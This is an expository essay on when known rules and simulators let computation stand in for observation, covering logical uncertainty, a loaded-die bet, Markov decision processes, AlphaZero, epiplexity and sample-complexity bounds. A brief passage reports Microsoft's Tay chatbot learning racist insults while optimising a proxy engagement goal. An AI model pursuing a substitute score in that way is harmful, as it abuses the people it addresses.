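# When known rules and simulators let computation replace observation

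## Problems limited by information and problems limited by computation

An agent (a person or program that makes decisions) can improve a decision by observing more of the world or by computing more from what it already knows. A chess program needs only to compute. Its programmers give it the rules, and it can generate all the experience it needs by playing against itself, so only computing power limits how well it plays. A robot, a doctor or a chemist has no such rules and must look, test and measure. With simulators, weather models and programs trained on recorded data, computation replaces some of the observation but not all of it. How much it can replace depends on the kind of problem the agent faces.

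In an information-limited problem, the agent has not observed a fact that the decision depends on, so more thinking does not improve the decision. A problem is computation-limited if the agent already has all the information it needs and only has to calculate the best decision.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate nearly the same distinction with a box. A ball enters through a chute, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (a complicated chain of ramps and levers), and drops out of one of two exits. An observer who does not know which machine is in the box lacks information, but even one with the full blueprint may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not account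 for it, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Programmers meet it daily, because one can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs, as *New report* (2015) puts it. That report is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked. The purest case may be the one in *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, which asks whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The answer is already settled and no observation bears on it, yet a sensible person can only assign a probability of 50%.

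Chess and Go are also limited by computation. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that follows every line of play to its end and works backwards. The rules therefore determine the value of every position, but the full tree of games is far too large to build. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2024) points out that Go has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe.

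A rough test is to imagine the agent with unlimited computing power. The problem is limited by computation if the agent's decision would improve, and by information if the agent could still go wrong because it lacks a fact. Most practical problems are limited by both.

### A bet on four rolls of a die

Suppose a bet at even odds pays if four rolls of a die show at least one six. With a fair die, the chance of no six in four rolls is (5/6)^4, or 48.2%, so the bet wins 51.8% of the time and gains about 3.5 cents on average for each dollar staked. An agent that cannot do the arithmetic can simulate the game instead. A million simulated games estimate the same 51.8% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points.

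Suppose the real die shows a six 15% of the time instead of 16.7%. The chance of winning falls to 1 − 0.85^4, or 47.8%, and the bet loses 4.4 cents per dollar. The agent's simulator still uses a fair die, so a million simulated games still give a win rate of 51.8%. Simulating a billion games would only narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure.

Rolling the real die would help. The share of sixes in *n* rolls has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the chance of a six. The two dice differ by 1.67 percentage points, which equals two standard errors when *n* is about 2,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rolls needed. A die that shows six 15.9% of the time makes the bet even, and telling it from a fair die takes about 9,700 rolls. If the agent records only whether it won or lost each game, it needs about 630 games, or 2,500 rolls, to separate the original two dice,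 because the record omits the number of sixes.

So the problem has one number in it that has to come from the die, and everything else is arithmetic.

### The basic concepts of sequential decisions

Most decisions of interest come in sequences, where each choice changes what the agent faces next. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to make such choices, models these sequences as Markov decision processes. The terms below follow *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025).

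| Term | Meaning | In chess | In the die bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Whatever about the present bears on what happens next | The position, whose turn it is, castling rights and so on | Rolls left, and whether a six has come up |
| Action | A choice open to the agent | A legal move | Take the bet or decline it |
| Transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | How the pieces move, plus the opponent's reply | Each roll shows a six with probability *p* |
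| Reward | A number the agent receives for an action in a state | 1, 0 or −1 when the game ends | A dollar won or lost |
| Policy | A rule that says which action to take in each state | A way of choosing a move in any position | "Take the bet whenever someone offers it" |
| Value | The total reward a policy earns on average from a given state | The expected result of the game | +3.5 cents with the fair die, −4.4 with the loaded one |

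When a task has no natural end, the total reward could grow without limit, so theorists multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a policy is then the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The horizon is the number of future steps that matter to the decision. For a task with a fixed end, it is the number of steps left. With discounting, it is effectively 1/(1−γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

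A small error in a simulator can add up over a long horizon. Suppose a gambler accepts the die bet repeatedly, once per step, with γ at 0.99. The value is $3.55 with the simulator's fair die, but the real die gives a loss of $4.40. An error of 1.67 percentage points in one number changes the value by nearly eight dollars on one-dollar stakes, because the same error enters at every step.

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next, any number of times. It can start from any state, including ones the agent has never reached, whereas the real world continues only from its current state. In their theorems about simulators, Chi and colleagues assume that the answers come from the true transition rule. An engineer's simulator uses the engineer's version of that rule. If the two agree perfectly, the agent has exact rules. Otherwise there is model error,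 the difference between what the model predicts and what actually happens.

Planning means computing a good policy from a model, without further contact with the world. For the die bet, the calculation starts at the last roll and works backwards. With one roll left and no six so far, the chance of winning is 16.7%. With two left, it is 1/6 plus 5/6 of that chance, or 30.6%. Repeating the step gives 42.1% for three rolls and 51.8% for four. The methods that Chi and colleagues describe do this for every state at once, and at each state they also pick the action with the highest value. An agent that stops before it has found the best policy for its model has planning error, which is the value it loses by not finishing the calculation. A chess program has plenty of planning error but no model error, the reverse of the gambler with the wrong die.

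When nobody can supply the transition rule, the agent has to learn from samples. In the model-based approach, it tries each action in each state many times, counts how often each next state follows, and plans using those frequencies as the rule. The gambler, for example, would roll the die 2,000 times and use the observed share of sixes in the calculation above. The model-free approach adjusts the policy or the value estimates directly from what happened, much as a gambler might keep a running average of winnings. Both approaches run just as well on samples from a simulator as on samples from the world. This makes simulation attractive, but it also means that the algorithm does not detect when the simulator is wrong.

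### Five conditions that chess and Go meet

In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported researchers' doubts about how well its method would work beyond games. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said all the successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, saw "a huge difference" between a perfect model and one estimated from data. Pedro Domingos, of the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing", and Noam Brown, then at Carnegie Mellon, complained that most of the field was neglecting hidden information. These remarks are too old to show what machines can do now, but the distinctions they draw are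 still useful.

Together with the definitions above, they suggest a checklist for replacing observation with computation. None of these researchers proposed the checklist in this form.

1. Exact rules: the agent has a simulator with no error.
2. Known present state: the agent can see where things stand, or the rules give the odds of whatever it cannot see.
3. Outcomes scored by the rules: the rules themselves say how good a result is.
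4. Other players the agent can supply itself: a copy of the agent can take every other part.
5. Cheap runs: the agent can afford to play the thing through a very large number of times.

Computation can readily replace observation in board games because their rules are fully known. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, determine when a game was over and score the result. It played both sides of 44 million training games of chess in nine hours.

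Simulators lack exact rules for some tasks, such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. Finn, who was training robot arms at the time, told Quanta Magazine that simulators supplied the basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so bottle caps and surgery still required practice in the real world. Roboticists call such differences between simulation and reality the reality gap. A simulator may also lack something that nobody would have thought to include. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search, set to build an oscillator, instead used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the seemingly relevant features would never have produced that design.

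In medical diagnosis and business negotiation, two of Quanta Magazine's examples, part of the present state is hidden. Self-play can still work when information is hidden. Libratus, the poker program that Brown built with Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals in January 2017 without seeing their cards. But the rules of poker specify the deck, so a program can deal the unseen cards to itself at the right odds, whereas the odds that a patient has a given disease come from observing earlier patients.

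Pinball is hard to predict even though its laws are familiar, because small uncertainties about the ball's present position grow quickly. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that the uncertainty grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely extends the prediction by one bounce. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that skilled players can still get enormous scores by keeping the ball on paths that earn points. That seems right, and it shows that doing well in a system is different from predicting it. But the players succeed by watching the ball and correcting as they go, so their scores are little evidence that computation can replace observation.

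A self-driving car, another example from Quanta Magazine, should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life, but no rulebook combines these demands into a single score. Optimizing a substitute score can go badly wrong. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, had the goal of engaging people, and it learned to use racist insults because they did this best. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. More computing power would only have made Tay better at pursuing the same goal.

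Driving is also poorly suited to self-play because copies of the program cannot stand in for everyone on the road. Self-play works well in chess because a copy of the program is always an opponent of equal strength. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta that such an opponent immediately exploits anything the player discovers. Copies of a driving program can drive the other cars in a simulation, but they cannot show how a cyclist would behave, and cyclists were among the things that driving simulators of the time handled poorly. Negotiation has the same problem. Two copies of a program may become very good at bargaining with each other without learning what a particular supplier wants.

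Simulating a system can take a lot of computation even when its rules are known accurately. Physicists have the equations of quantum mechanics, but they generally assume that quantum systems are too complex for ordinary computers to model, as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses. Hassabis suspects that more of nature will prove tractable than this implies. Where no usable simulator exists, each run has to happen in the real world, and Chi and colleagues name clinical trials among the settings where data are slow, costly or risky to collect. A trial needs a new patient for every run, while AlphaZero played well over a thousand games of chess a second.

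Hassabis gives a shorter checklist in both the Nobel lecture and the conversation with Manyika. A problem suits current AI methods if it has a huge space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The objective matches the third condition here, and the simulator covers the first and the fifth. Unlike the conditions here, Hassabis's checklist accepts a large enough stock of observations in place of a simulator. Protein folding qualified this way, because AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Hassabis is asking where AI will work, and only some of those problems can be solved without anyone collecting observations.

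### What different kinds of evidence can show

The die shows roughly what to expect from each kind of evidence on that narrower question. A theorem is exact under its assumptions. For example, if sixes come up one time in six, the bet wins 51.8% of the time, whoever is betting. But no theorem can establish whether the die on the table meets that assumption. In a controlled experiment, a researcher can load the die by known amounts, or change the number of simulated games, and measure how the losses change. This isolates causes, but only in settings simple enough to control.

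Trials on physical machines catch errors that nobody thought to model, but the runs are few and the cause of a failure is often unclear. Working systems, such as a forecasting service or a fleet of driverless taxis, have real stakes and long records. However, their results depend on both observation and computation, and an outsider has trouble telling how much each contributed.

The remaining evidence consists of arguments about reasoners more capable than any that exist, which nobody can test yet. These arguments are only as reliable as their premises, but they can expose an assumption behind the other evidence. For instance, the figure of 2,000 rolls holds only if rolling is the only way to learn about the die. A cleverer gambler might float the die in salt water to check its balance, or think about who is offering the bet. Those are observations too, but they take far less effort than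 2,000 rolls.

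## What theory says when the rules are fully known

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, which fit into a few hundred bytes, and a training procedure that fits into a short program. Training produced a neural network of tens of millions of adjustable numbers that played at a superhuman level without having seen any human games. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in that network came from, since the two standard theories of information seem to imply that it contains hardly any.

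### Why computation seems to add no information

In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits, so more surprising outcomes carry more information. The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits its outcomes carry. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W, on average. If X is a roll of the die and W is whether the roll is even, I(X;W) is 1 bit, because W has an entropy of 1 bit and the roll determines W.

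If someone computes Y from X with no other access to W, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W) by the data processing inequality. This is why the gambler in the die bet needed more rolls to detect the loaded die from a record of wins and losses than from a full record of the sixes.

Similarly, a deterministic calculation *f* cannot raise entropy, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Self-play programs usually take their random choices from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking digits. If the seed has 64 bits, the whole training run, including the final network, has at most 64 bits of entropy.

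Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), is defined without probabilities, as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. Computation cannot add much here either, because K(f(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(f) + *c*. Running the shortest program for *x* and feeding the result to the program for f prints f(*x*), and the constant *c* is the length of the code needed to join the two programs. By this measure, AlphaZero's network can be only slightly more complex than the rules, the training program and the seed combined.

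Leonid Levin stated an algorithmic counterpart of the data processing inequality in 1974 without proof. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) supplies the proofs. The mutual information of two strings is I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. For any algorithm A, I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c, where *c* depends on A but not on the strings. Random guessing hardly helps, because the probability that random choices add *n* bits about *y* beyond this bound is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

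This seems to contradict the ordinary experience of computing something to find it out. In *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), Abramsky recalls that an eminent physicist asked him how computation could increase information when Shannon's theory rules it out, and that he had no convincing reply. The essay offers two partial answers. First, much of the usefulness of computing comes from making a small part of the input explicit and discarding the rest. Second, what counts as a gain depends on the user. For example, one person wants to get from 3 × 5 to 15, while another wants the prime factors of 15. Abramsky concludes that a theory of information needs to include the agent who does the computing, which the classical theories leave out.

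### What an observer with limited computing power can learn

Finzi and colleagues build such a theory. They trace the puzzle to Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, which both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules, and so would learn nothing from AlphaZero's network. For anyone else, having a description of the training program is quite different from having the network it produces after thousands of hours on specialised chips.

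Their definition starts with a time limit T. Take every program P that can assign a probability to any possible data set, and generate samples, within that limit. The cost of describing the data X with the help of P is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to pin down the data, given the program's predictions. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. The epiplexity of X (short for epistemic complexity) is S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A string of alternating digits scores low on both. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives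 every string the same probability.

With these definitions, computation can create information. Let G be a pseudorandom generator of the kind used in cryptography, which stretches a random seed U_k of *k* bits into *n* bits. No test that runs in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can tell its output from coin flips, except with a tiny advantage ε(k). For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

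n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c and S(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

The *n*-bit output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost completely random to an observer with limited computing time, and it has almost no structure for that observer to learn. Since the seed has only about *k* bits of entropy, running the generator adds roughly *n* − *k* bits of time-bounded entropy. Stretching a 256-bit seed into a million bits leaves the Shannon entropy at 256 bits but raises the time-bounded entropy to nearly a million.

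The proof turns any good predictor into a test. Suppose an efficient program P favours some strings, giving each a probability at least 2ᵗ times higher than 2⁻ⁿ. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most one string in 2ᵗ can be favoured, so coin flips produce a favoured string with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. The generator produces one with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε(k), because otherwise checking for favoured strings would distinguish its output from coin flips. Summing this bound over all values of *t* shows that P saves hardly any bits on average. The argument assumes, as cryptographers do, that such generators exist.

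However, this theorem is about noise, whereas AlphaZero's network contains structure in the form of chess knowledge. The theory is much weaker on structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this is a very modest amount, and the proof does not produce an example. The case that computation creates useful structure therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

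The main experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the last row from the first without seeing the rows between. For each rule, they measured the information in 100 million tokens of final rows.

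| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | The networks quickly learned to predict the row |
| 30 | Flips the left neighbour's value if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None | The networks made no progress |
| 54 | Flips the cell's own value if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Predictions kept improving as computing power grew |

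The three programs are almost the same length and run for the same number of steps. Rule 15 just shifts and inverts the pattern, so 48 steps amount to one long shift. Rule 30 scrambles the row. Rule 54 produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a network can learn to recognise them.

Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do in a moment. A short program would therefore predict every row perfectly, and under the strict definition rule 30 would have almost no time-bounded entropy for an observer with time to run it. Finzi and colleagues could not search over all programs, so they estimated both quantities from how transformers learn. A rough version of the estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and its final error level. The measurements, including those for rule 30, therefore show what transformers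 learn at a given budget, which may be far from what the best program could do.

A further experiment with rule 54 fits AlphaZero's situation better. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they got more, probably because they were learning more kinds of moving patterns and collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly became the better method, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly, which made it unnecessary to learn a large stock of patterns as a substitute for the calculation.

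Finzi and colleagues interpret chess the same way. AlphaZero does not have time to search every line of play, so its network stores shortcuts in millions of parameters. On this account, those megabytes of parameters hold real information for any player with limited computing power, and that information came from the computation.

### What computation cannot add

Running known rules reveals nothing about a fact that neither the rules nor the data contain. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a learner that studies a mechanism M in the outside world by computing an output Y from observations D and background knowledge B. More computing can bring the information Y carries about M closer to the amount in D and B together, but cannot raise it above that limit, so I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B).

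They illustrate this with a list of *n* entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 at an unknown position M. A learner with time to read *b* entries gains, on average, log₂ n − ((n−b)/n) log₂(n−b) bits about M. If the list has 1,024 entries, reading half of them yields 5.5 of the 10 bits needed, and reading the rest yields the other 4.5. If only 512 of the entries were saved, reading them all also yields 5.5 bits, but the learner then has nothing left to read. A learner who runs out of time halfway through the full list has a computation-limited problem, while one who finishes the half list has an information-limited problem, even though both know the same amount about M on average.

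Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment that shows both limits. They hid the first *h* cells of a 32-cell row, with *h* between 0 and 5, and trained a network to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The network predicts one cell at a time, so it can use the cells already revealed to work out the hidden ones. The computing power it needed to learn this grew exponentially with *h*. But its total error settled at *h* bits, one for each hidden cell, and neither larger networks nor more training data lowered it.

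*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes the same ceiling in physics. A long chain of random events connects the equations of particle physics to the signals in a detector, and no formula gives the probability of a particular signal. Physicists therefore simulate collisions to find out what their theory predicts. The simulation makes the theory's consequences usable, but no program can recover what the detector failed to record. If a detector's limited resolution leaves a systematic uncertainty of 5%, reducing the statistical uncertainty to 0.1% gains nothing. Enlarging a data set by rotating pictures of galaxies helps for a similar reason to simulation, because it puts into usable form something physicists already knew, that orientation does not matter.

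Finzi and colleagues write that computation creates information, while Zenil and colleagues write that it only makes existing information accessible. The disagreement seems mostly about wording, since both groups accept the data processing inequality and hold that a limited learner gets more out of the same data by computing more. But their measures differ. Zenil and colleagues count bits about a particular outside mechanism. Finzi and colleagues' compute-bounded measure, epiplexity, counts structure in the data, whatever that structure is about, so a simulator with the wrong physics could produce data with high epiplexity. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) separates the quantities for a similar reason. It defines an agent's knowledge of its environment by mutual information and does not treat the compute-bounded measure as an estimate of that knowledge.

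Zenil and colleagues also explain why self-play can improve a program when training a model on its own output generally does not. A successor trained only to reproduce a model's output can at best be an exact copy of that model. In self-play, the policy changes but the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed, and these determine which games count as successes. Chess also has no outside mechanism left to discover, so only calculation remains, though there can be far too much of it to complete.

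### How far perfect play is out of reach

Backward induction, the method behind the die bet's calculation, also solves any two-player game with a finite number of positions, no chance and no hidden information. It starts by labelling every final position as won, lost or drawn. In any other position, the player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and loses if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. When no more wins or losses can be found, the remaining positions are draws.

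The program is short, but it has to deal with every position. The table assumes a computer that handles 10¹⁵ positions a second.

| Game | Possible positions | Time to label them all | Result of perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | Less than a billionth of a second | Draw |
| Draughts (8 × 8 board) | About 5 × 10²⁰ | 6 days | Draw |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.6 × 10²² years | Unknown |
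| Go (19 × 19 board) | About 10¹⁷⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ years | Unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta solved draughts in 2007, after 18 years of work on much slower machines. They worked backwards to build a database of all positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached it. A proof that a player can at least draw needs only one good move for that player at each turn, along with every possible reply, so the search examined only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million. A chess proof that examined the same share would still cover 10³⁸ positions, which would take the computer in the table about 3 × 10¹⁵ years.

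A cleverer method might skip far more, but complexity theory limits what such methods can achieve. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, generalised to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the size of the input, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so generalised chess has none either. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the simplest version of the rule against repeating positions. These theorems rule out any fast method for perfect play that works on boards of every size. They do not show how hard chess is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board or apply to play that is very good but imperfect.

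AlphaZero's planning error may be small, but nobody can measure it exactly without solving the game.

### Planning without visiting every state

An agent can make near-perfect decisions without visiting every state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved this in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* for any problem with a simulator, including problems with infinitely many states. Their algorithm chooses an action only for the current state and starts afresh after each step, rather than computing a complete policy in advance.

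1. From the current state, try each of the *k* available actions C times in the simulator, and note the reward and the next state each time.
2. Do the same from every state reached, and continue to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up. The estimated value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
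5. Take the action with the highest estimate at the top.

This is backward induction on a small random sample of the possible futures. The running time is proportional to (kC)^H. The required C and H depend on the number of actions, the size of the rewards, the discount factor γ and the permitted error, but not on the number of states. The number of states doesn't matter because the algorithm needs only the average value of the next states, not the probability of each one. A random sample can estimate that average well however many states there are, much as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

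The running time grows exponentially with search depth. With two actions and three samples of each, a depth of 5 requires 7,776 paths, a depth of 10 about 60 million and a depth of 20 about 4 × 10¹⁵. The guarantee requires far larger numbers. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. For an allowed error of 1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples per action, for a running time above 10⁸⁷⁰. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical program would need much less. The method saves no computation in chess, because each move leads to exactly one position. With no randomness to average over, the algorithm becomes an ordinary search through all moves.

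Kearns and colleagues show that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose an agent chooses left or right H times in a row, and only one of the 2^H possible sequences earns a reward. The simulator is always correct, but until the agent tries the right sequence, each result rules out only one possibility. This is the earlier problem of finding a single 1 in a long list, and with H at 60, the list has more than 10¹⁸ entries.

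Extra knowledge about the rules can remove the exponential growth in computation. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) replaces the branching tree with one shared set of sampled states for each future step. It evaluates every candidate action against the same set, weighting each state by how likely that action is to lead there. With 1,000 states per step, 10 actions per state and 50 steps, this takes about half a billion weights. The computation needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that different actions lead to overlapping sets of states and that similar states have similar values, among other conditions. Robot-like control problems with some noise in the motion may satisfy the overlap condition, but chess does not. The main version also needs the actual transition probabilities, whereas the method of Kearns and colleagues needs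 only samples.

A chess program can also shorten the search by using a trained network to estimate the values of the states where the search stops. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues has to look so far ahead partly because it gives those states a value of zero. Discounting shrinks an error in their values by a factor of γ for each step back to the starting state. With γ = 0.9 and values of up to 10, a guess of zero can be wrong by 10, and it takes 44 steps to shrink that error to 0.1. If the network can estimate the values to within 1, 22 steps are enough. With six sampled branches per step, the number of paths falls from about 10³⁴ to about 10¹⁷.

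## What theory says when the model is learned or wrong

An agent without exact rules has to plan with a model that it estimated from samples or that somebody wrote down approximately. Either way, the model will have some error. Theorists have worked out how many samples keep this error small and how much it can worsen the agent's decisions.

### How many samples a near-optimal policy takes

In the model-based approach, the agent samples every action in every state N times and computes the best policy for the observed frequencies. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this policy is very likely to be within ε of the best possible one, from every starting state, once the total number of samples reaches about

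SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and ε is the loss of value the agent will accept. The discount factor γ enters through the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the reward rule in advance. The formula omits a constant and a logarithmic factor, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so the agent accepts a loss of 1% of the maximum. The formula gives 100,000 samples for each of 10,000 state-action pairs, or a billion samples. A simulator running a million steps a second produces them in 17 minutes, while a machine that performs one real trial a second needs 32 years. The theorem is the same in both cases, but a program with exact rules can compute the samples, whereas the machine has to observe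 them in the world. The 32 years is an underestimate, because the procedure needs trials from every state and the machine would have to get to each state first.

Turning the samples into a policy takes little computation either way. Value iteration repeatedly applies the backward step from the die bet to all states at once. Chi and colleagues show that each pass multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 150 passes reduce an initial error of 10 to about a millionth. The learned rule has at most 10 million entries (1,000 possible next states for each pair), so 150 passes take at most 1.5 billion multiplications, or a second or two on an ordinary computer.

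The number of pairs appears in the formula because the theorem treats them as unrelated, so samples of one give no information about the others. The factor 1/ε² arises for the same reason as in the die bet, where halving the gap quadrupled the number of rolls. The horizon, H = 1/(1−γ), is cubed because of how errors add up over the steps. The agent estimates the average value of the next state with an error of about σ/√N, where σ is the spread of the next states' values, and this error enters at each of about H steps. The spread can be as large as H at some steps but not at all of them, because the variance of the total reward is at most H² and is divided among the steps. The total error is therefore about H^1.5/√N, which leads to H³/ε² samples per pair. If the spread were H at every step, the total error would be about H²/√N and the agent would need H⁴/ε² samples per pair, ten times as many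 in the example.

Earlier proofs required far more data. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a bound in 1999, for a restricted family of problems, that grew with the seventh power of the horizon H, giving ten trillion samples in the example. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020) proved a bound that grows with the cube of the horizon for fairly accurate policies in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) extended it to every level of accuracy, using slightly modified planners, in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also conclude that no method can reliably beat a random guess with fewer than about H samples per state-action pair (ten in the example).

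Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and two co-authors showed in 2013 that no method can do much better than the cube on every problem. Chen and colleagues give a version of the proof with two worlds that are hard to tell apart. The worlds are like machines that give a reward of 1 per step until they break and nothing afterwards. With the numbers above, one machine breaks on 3.70% of steps and the other on 3.26%. They are worth 7.50 and 7.73, so no single estimate is within 0.1 of both. Separating them by two standard errors, the criterion used for the loaded die, takes about 7,400 samples. A longer horizon requires more samples, because smaller differences in the breakdown rate matter and rare breakdowns take many trials to observe.

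The agent can find a good policy without learning the transition rule accurately. With a million states instead of a thousand, the rule has ten trillion probabilities, but the formula requires only a trillion samples. As in sparse sampling, the planner needs only the average value of the next states, not each probability.

### How one-step errors add up

Often the agent has a model of a given quality and can collect only a limited number of samples. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma (2002) bounds how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world.

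The lemma uses a measure of one-step error, δ, which is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If a real machine breaks 1% of the time and the model leaves out breakdowns, δ is 0.01. Many papers instead add up the absolute differences in probability over all next states, which gives 2δ because it counts the misplaced share twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

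Take any fixed policy, and write V(s) for its real value from state s and V̂(s) for its value in the model. Let P and P̂ be the real and modelled probabilities of each next state s′, and assume for now that the model has the right reward r(s). Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

The proof takes four steps.

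1. Subtract the equations, which cancels the reward, and then add and subtract γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′). This gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂)V + γ Σ P̂(V − V̂).
2. The sum with (P − P̂) is the cost of misjudging one step. The model misplaces at most δ of the probability, and values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1−γ).
3. The sum with (V − V̂) is an average of the value gaps at the next states. If D is the largest gap at any state, the sum is at most D.
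4. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD. Solving for D gives D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The horizon appears twice in the bound because the model can be wrong at every step, and each mistake can lose all the remaining value. If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ρ per step, the bound grows by only ρ/(1−γ), because a wrong reward does not send the agent to a wrong state.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the lemma greatly overstates the damage from large errors. The table uses γ = 0.99, so no policy can be worth more than 100.

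| Misplaced probability per step (δ) | Largest gap by the original lemma | Largest gap by the tight bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

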